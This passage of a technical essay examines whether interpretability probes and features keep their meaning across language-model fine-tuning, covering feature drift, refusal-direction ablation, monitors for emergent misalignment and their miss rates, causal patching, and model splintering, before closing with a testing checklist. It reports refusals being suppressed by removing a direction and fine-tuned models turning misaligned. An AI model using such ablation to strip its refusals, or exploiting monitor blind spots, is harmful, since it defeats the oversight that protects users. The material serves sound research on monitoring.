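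To find more candidates, the developer can also run a large set of unlabelled requests through both checkpoints, use an alignment map to carry the old probe over to the new checkpoint, and ask people to label the requests whose scores changed most. Requests on which the carried and refitted probes disagree are also worth labelling. This finds alternatives nobody had thought of, but only if they affect those probes' scores.

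If the disputed examples are held out of every fitting set, a probe can't learn whether to follow A or B, because both fit the clear cases equally well. In the unchanged toy layer, the least-squares solution with the smallest weights splits the weight equally between A and B and gives every disputed example a score of 0. To find out whether the layer still separates the two concepts, the developer can add half of the disputed examples to the fitting set, fit another probe, and test it on the other half.

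### Old features that fire on different inputs

Sparse autoencoders show in more detail what fine-tuning changes. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained them on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, then applied them unchanged to the chat versions. Each autoencoder had 65,536 features, with 100 active on any token. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. Autoencoders trained on the chat models did about 9% better than those trained on the base models.

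They then looked only at tokens for which the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9, typically 13–17% of tokens depending on the layer. For these they computed two ratios:

explained ratio = ‖x_chat − x̂_chat‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

intersection ratio = (number of features active in both models) / (number active in at least one)

Here x̂_chat is the old dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activation. The explained ratio was 0.3–0.7, so the reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base model's activation was. The intersection ratio was 0.1–0.5, so if each model had 100 active features, they would share about 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire rather than creating new ones.

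That doesn't show that any concept has changed meaning. An old dictionary is a collection of frozen readouts, so if the network merely rotates a concept, the old features will fire on different inputs even though the network still treats the same inputs as instances of the concept. Galichin and colleagues also selected the tokens on which the models differ most. It would be useful to compare their intersection ratio with the ratio for two equally distant activations within a single model.

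Their study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B adds a causal test. They selected two sets of 64 old features that responded most strongly to harmful requests compared with harmless ones, one set using the chat model's activations and the other using the base model's. Only five features were in both sets. They then combined the features in each set to approximate the chat model's refusal direction. The direction built from the chat model's set had a cosine of only 0.51 with the true direction, but removing it suppressed refusals about as well as removing the true direction. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a sample of harmless requests. The direction built from the base model's set had much weaker effects.

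Features already in the base model's dictionary can come to control refusal after fine-tuning. The prompt format may explain part of the difference between the sets of features, because the chat model received its usual template while the base model received plain text, and the activations came from different tokens.

Features can also change a lot even when whole activations barely change. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, arithmetic, safety and tool use. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at layer 22, where the changes were largest.

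| Training task | Whole activations | Feature values in the old dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Safety | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool use | 0.976 | 0.873 |

The toy layer has the same property. If A reverses for a request with the activation (1, 1, 10), the activation becomes (−1, 1, 10), and the cosine between the old and new activations is still 0.98.

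To find out which features had changed, Chopra computed the main directions in which fine-tuning had moved the activations. He then shifted the old activations by one standard deviation along each direction and counted the features that switched on or off. Some of these features had no obvious connection to the training task. But a tiny shift can flip a feature that is close to its threshold, and the study tested only one small model and had no control for ordinary further training. Counting flips is therefore a sensitive way to find features to inspect, but a flip is weak evidence that a feature's meaning has changed.

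*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) reports a causal test on words used in two different contexts. Copying a word's final-layer activations from one context to the other changed the model's predictions, even though the activations looked similar in both.

### Movement in harmless and harmful training alike

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tested how reliably movement along a direction such as harmlessness shows that training has gone wrong. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad medical advice, can make it behave dangerously on unrelated prompts, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The team took directions for seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four models before fine-tuning.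 Every ten training steps, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction.

Most of the movement was along a single combination of the seven traits. In the Llama and Gemma models, training on ordinary school mathematics moved the activations in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice did, but not as far.

The distance moved was not a reliable sign either. The team fine-tuned models on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with safe ones. Training on the safe answers caused 72% as much movement as training on the dangerous ones in Llama, and 65% as much in Qwen. Yet the models trained on safe answers gave misaligned answers to at most 0.46% of the test questions, compared with 7.4–26.4% for those trained on dangerous answers.

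A monitor trained on the full pattern across all seven traits missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints in the main test and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones, while one that used only the dominant combination missed 18.9%. But the monitor had to learn which patterns were dangerous from behavioural tests of earlier fine-tuned copies. When the team applied monitors from the smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibration, the version that had worked best missed every dangerous checkpoint. After recalibration, it missed 16.4%.

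The method also keeps its seven directions fixed, so it can't tell whether they still represent the same traits.

### Causal tests across checkpoints

The causal test in the toy example takes two matched inputs, with activations h and h_partner, and copies only the value that the probe w reads:

h′ = h + (w·h_partner − w·h) u

Here u is the concept's steering direction, scaled so that w·u = 1. The developer repeats this at both checkpoints, using a random direction of the same size as a control, and compares how often and which way the output changes.

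Another approach is to copy activations from one checkpoint to another on the same input. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used this to study how Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box. In the base model, 72 attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) together reproduced the full model's accuracy of 66%. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, and the same heads alone achieved 88–89% of that accuracy. Some of these heads fetch the object's name, and copying their output from a fine-tuned model into the base model raised the base model's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's. The heads therefore did the same job in both models, and the models shared enough of their coordinates for the copying to work without an alignment map.

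*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that whether a base model's direction still works after post-training depends on the concept. Activations that represented facts almost always worked when copied from base to post-trained models, but often failed when copied the other way, which suggests that post-training kept the old representations and added new ones. A truth direction from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B steered the chat model about as well as the chat model's own. But the base model's refusal direction had little effect on the chat model, which refused 98% of harmful requests normally, 95% with that direction removed, and 1% with its own refusal direction removed.

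The base model refused only 21% of these requests, so a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may represent mainly the requests' subject in the base model and the decision to refuse in the chat model. If so, the same labels and procedure produced directions for two different concepts, rather than for one concept that moved.

A concept can also stay in the same place while its effect reverses. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, the language model Pythia-160M gave the correct name a higher score than the repeated one only 32% of the time. Replacing the activation at the second "John" shifted the difference between the two scores by 0.95 towards the right answer early in training, but by 4.12 away from it at the end.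 The effect also reversed in larger Pythia models and in OLMo.

A test that records only the size of an effect would miss this reversal. However, replacing the activation with random numbers had almost the same effect as copying one from a similar sentence, so the experiment shows where the model uses the information but not what the information is. Dahiya and Blondin got closer to the mechanism by copying weights. One attention head in the finished model lowers the score of the repeated name. Copying that head's final weights into the early checkpoint closed 35–68% of the gap in preference between the early and final checkpoints, depending on model size.

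The layer to test may change as well. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how Gemma3-27B detects a concept that researchers have added to its activations. One component in layer 45 was important in the instruction-tuned model and in a version with refusal removed, but no single component had a meaningful effect in the base model. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the activations there had no effect. The same change had a strong effect only past the middle of the network, starting near layer 36. This result comes from one model and 28 base conversations, but it suggests that a developer who tests only the probe's own layer could wrongly conclude that the network has stopped using the concept.

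A null result is therefore ambiguous. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports failed attempts to control digit carrying in addition by changing models' activations, and warns that such failures do not show that the information is absent. Probes can also fail on activations that affect the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in the middle layers of a vision model that counts objects, where probes could barely read the count. In the final layers, probes exceeded 90% accuracy on activations that no longer affected the answer.

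A probe can also read a concept long before the model uses it. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) followed directions through eight checkpoints of models in six sizes and found that, most of the time, directions that probes could read had no causal effect on the output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe down into sparse features and found that the features closest to the probe's direction were not the best ones for changing the model's answers. Choosing features by both closeness and activity changed the answer in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as choosing by closeness alone. The angle between two probes therefore can't replace a causal test.

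### Refinement or corruption

A concept's meaning should sometimes change with further training, because a network that learns more should reclassify some examples. If its concept of fish includes whales, learning biology should remove them. Similarly, a network that learns how fraud works should start to recognise fraud in some requests it previously classified as innocent.

No geometric test can distinguish a justified reclassification from a mistaken one. Suppose further training moves the history student's question into the harmful class. The change is a mistake if the asker really is a student, but justified if the question is the first step of a crime that the old network failed to detect. The text is the same in both cases, so the activations at each checkpoint, and any score computed from them, are also the same.

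Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has studied this problem under the name of model splintering. In *technical model refinement formalism*, he describes a model by a set of features F, a set of environments E in which it applies, and a probability distribution Q. A refinement covers everything the old model covered and is better in some respect, such as accuracy. If q translates each new description back into the old terms, an old goal R extends to a new goal R* that satisfies

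R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every situation e that the old model covered. The goal splinters when several natural extensions meet this condition and disagree about new situations. For example, if all the harmful requests in the original data had both A and B, "refuse A" and "refuse B" fit the old labels equally well.

Armstrong thinks designers need a way to get from one imperfect model to the next, rather than a perfect definition that works in every possible world. People do this with their moral ideas when they meet a case they had not considered. When a goal splinters, he wants the AI to become more cautious and ask for human feedback. He also distinguishes cases where people know the answer but the AI does not from cases where human preferences are unsettled. In the second kind, more labels will not be enough, because someone has to decide what the concept should cover.

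He also recommends comparing each new model with the original examples instead of with the latest extension, because a series of natural-looking steps can still end at a goal that the original examples don't single out. If a developer compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, ten updates that each change a different 1% of answers could all look acceptable, even though together they would change 10%.

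Critics object, among other things, that Armstrong's account combines failures caused by new inputs with failures caused by changes to the model. A classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs will fail on a white cat even if nothing inside it changes. A developer can tell the two problems apart by also running the disputed example through the old checkpoint. Armstrong answers that similar remedies may work for both, but the distinction matters for prevention, since the first problem calls for better training examples and the second for control over updates.

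Another objection is that measures of uncertainty will miss some dangerous cases. Armstrong accepts that detection is a matter of degree. A third objection is that the most natural extension can be wrong. For example, a factory robot that sorts objects should leave alone the two samples in the visitors' display case, even though the samples themselves are no different from the rest. Deferring to people could solve this, but only if the robot detects that it should ask.

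One critic would instead tie the reward to features that refinement can't alter, such as the readings of particular sensors. This is close to the option that de Blanc rejected because designers care about the world rather than the signal. For a probe, the equivalent is to keep using the old checkpoint to score every request. That preserves the old meaning exactly, including its mistakes, but requires running a second network.

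The remaining option is to judge the changed examples one by one. Reviewers who don't know which checkpoint gave which answer can label them using the written definition and, where possible, later evidence, such as whether an account turned out to belong to a fraudster. The developer should count newly flagged and newly cleared requests separately. If reviewers prefer the new answer in 30 of 40 cases, the network has probably improved on average, but the other 10 could all be dangerous requests that it no longer flags.

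### An order for the tests

1. Check that both checkpoints receive exactly the same text, including any standing instructions, and that the probe reads the same layer and tokens.
2. Score clear anchors, at least 300 random ones and the disputed examples with the frozen probe at both checkpoints. Keep the results for the three groups separate. If nothing has moved more than it did between two earlier checkpoints, keep the probe and go to step 7.
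3. If AUC is steady but the share of harmless requests above the threshold has changed, set a new threshold and measure recall again. If the disputed examples are also steady, go to step 7.
4. If AUC has fallen or the disputed examples have moved, fit a map on ordinary text and carry the old probe across it. Also refit a probe on clear anchors. Keep the disputed examples out of both fits.
5. Score the disputed examples with the carried probe. If it gives the old answers and the refitted probe works on the clear cases, the concept has probably moved, and the carried probe can replace the old one after a check of its threshold.
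6. If the carried probe gives different answers, fit a probe that includes half of the disputed examples and test it on the rest. Success means that the layer still separates the two concepts, so this probe can recover the old one. If it fails, try other layers and a nonlinear readout before concluding that the old distinction is gone.
7. If anyone relies on the score as evidence of what the network will do, run the causal test for both the old concept and its suspected replacement. Use pairs that differ in only one of them, record the direction of each effect, and include later layers.
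8. Give the examples whose answers have changed to reviewers who don't know which checkpoint produced which answer.
9. If the reviewers support the new answers, update the written definition and refit the probe. If they support the old ones, use a probe that recovers the old concept, keep the old checkpoint as a monitor, or correct the training data and train again. If they can't agree, send such requests to a person until someone has settled the definition.
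10. Save the new checkpoint's activations and scores, but keep the original anchors and compare the next checkpoint with them as well.
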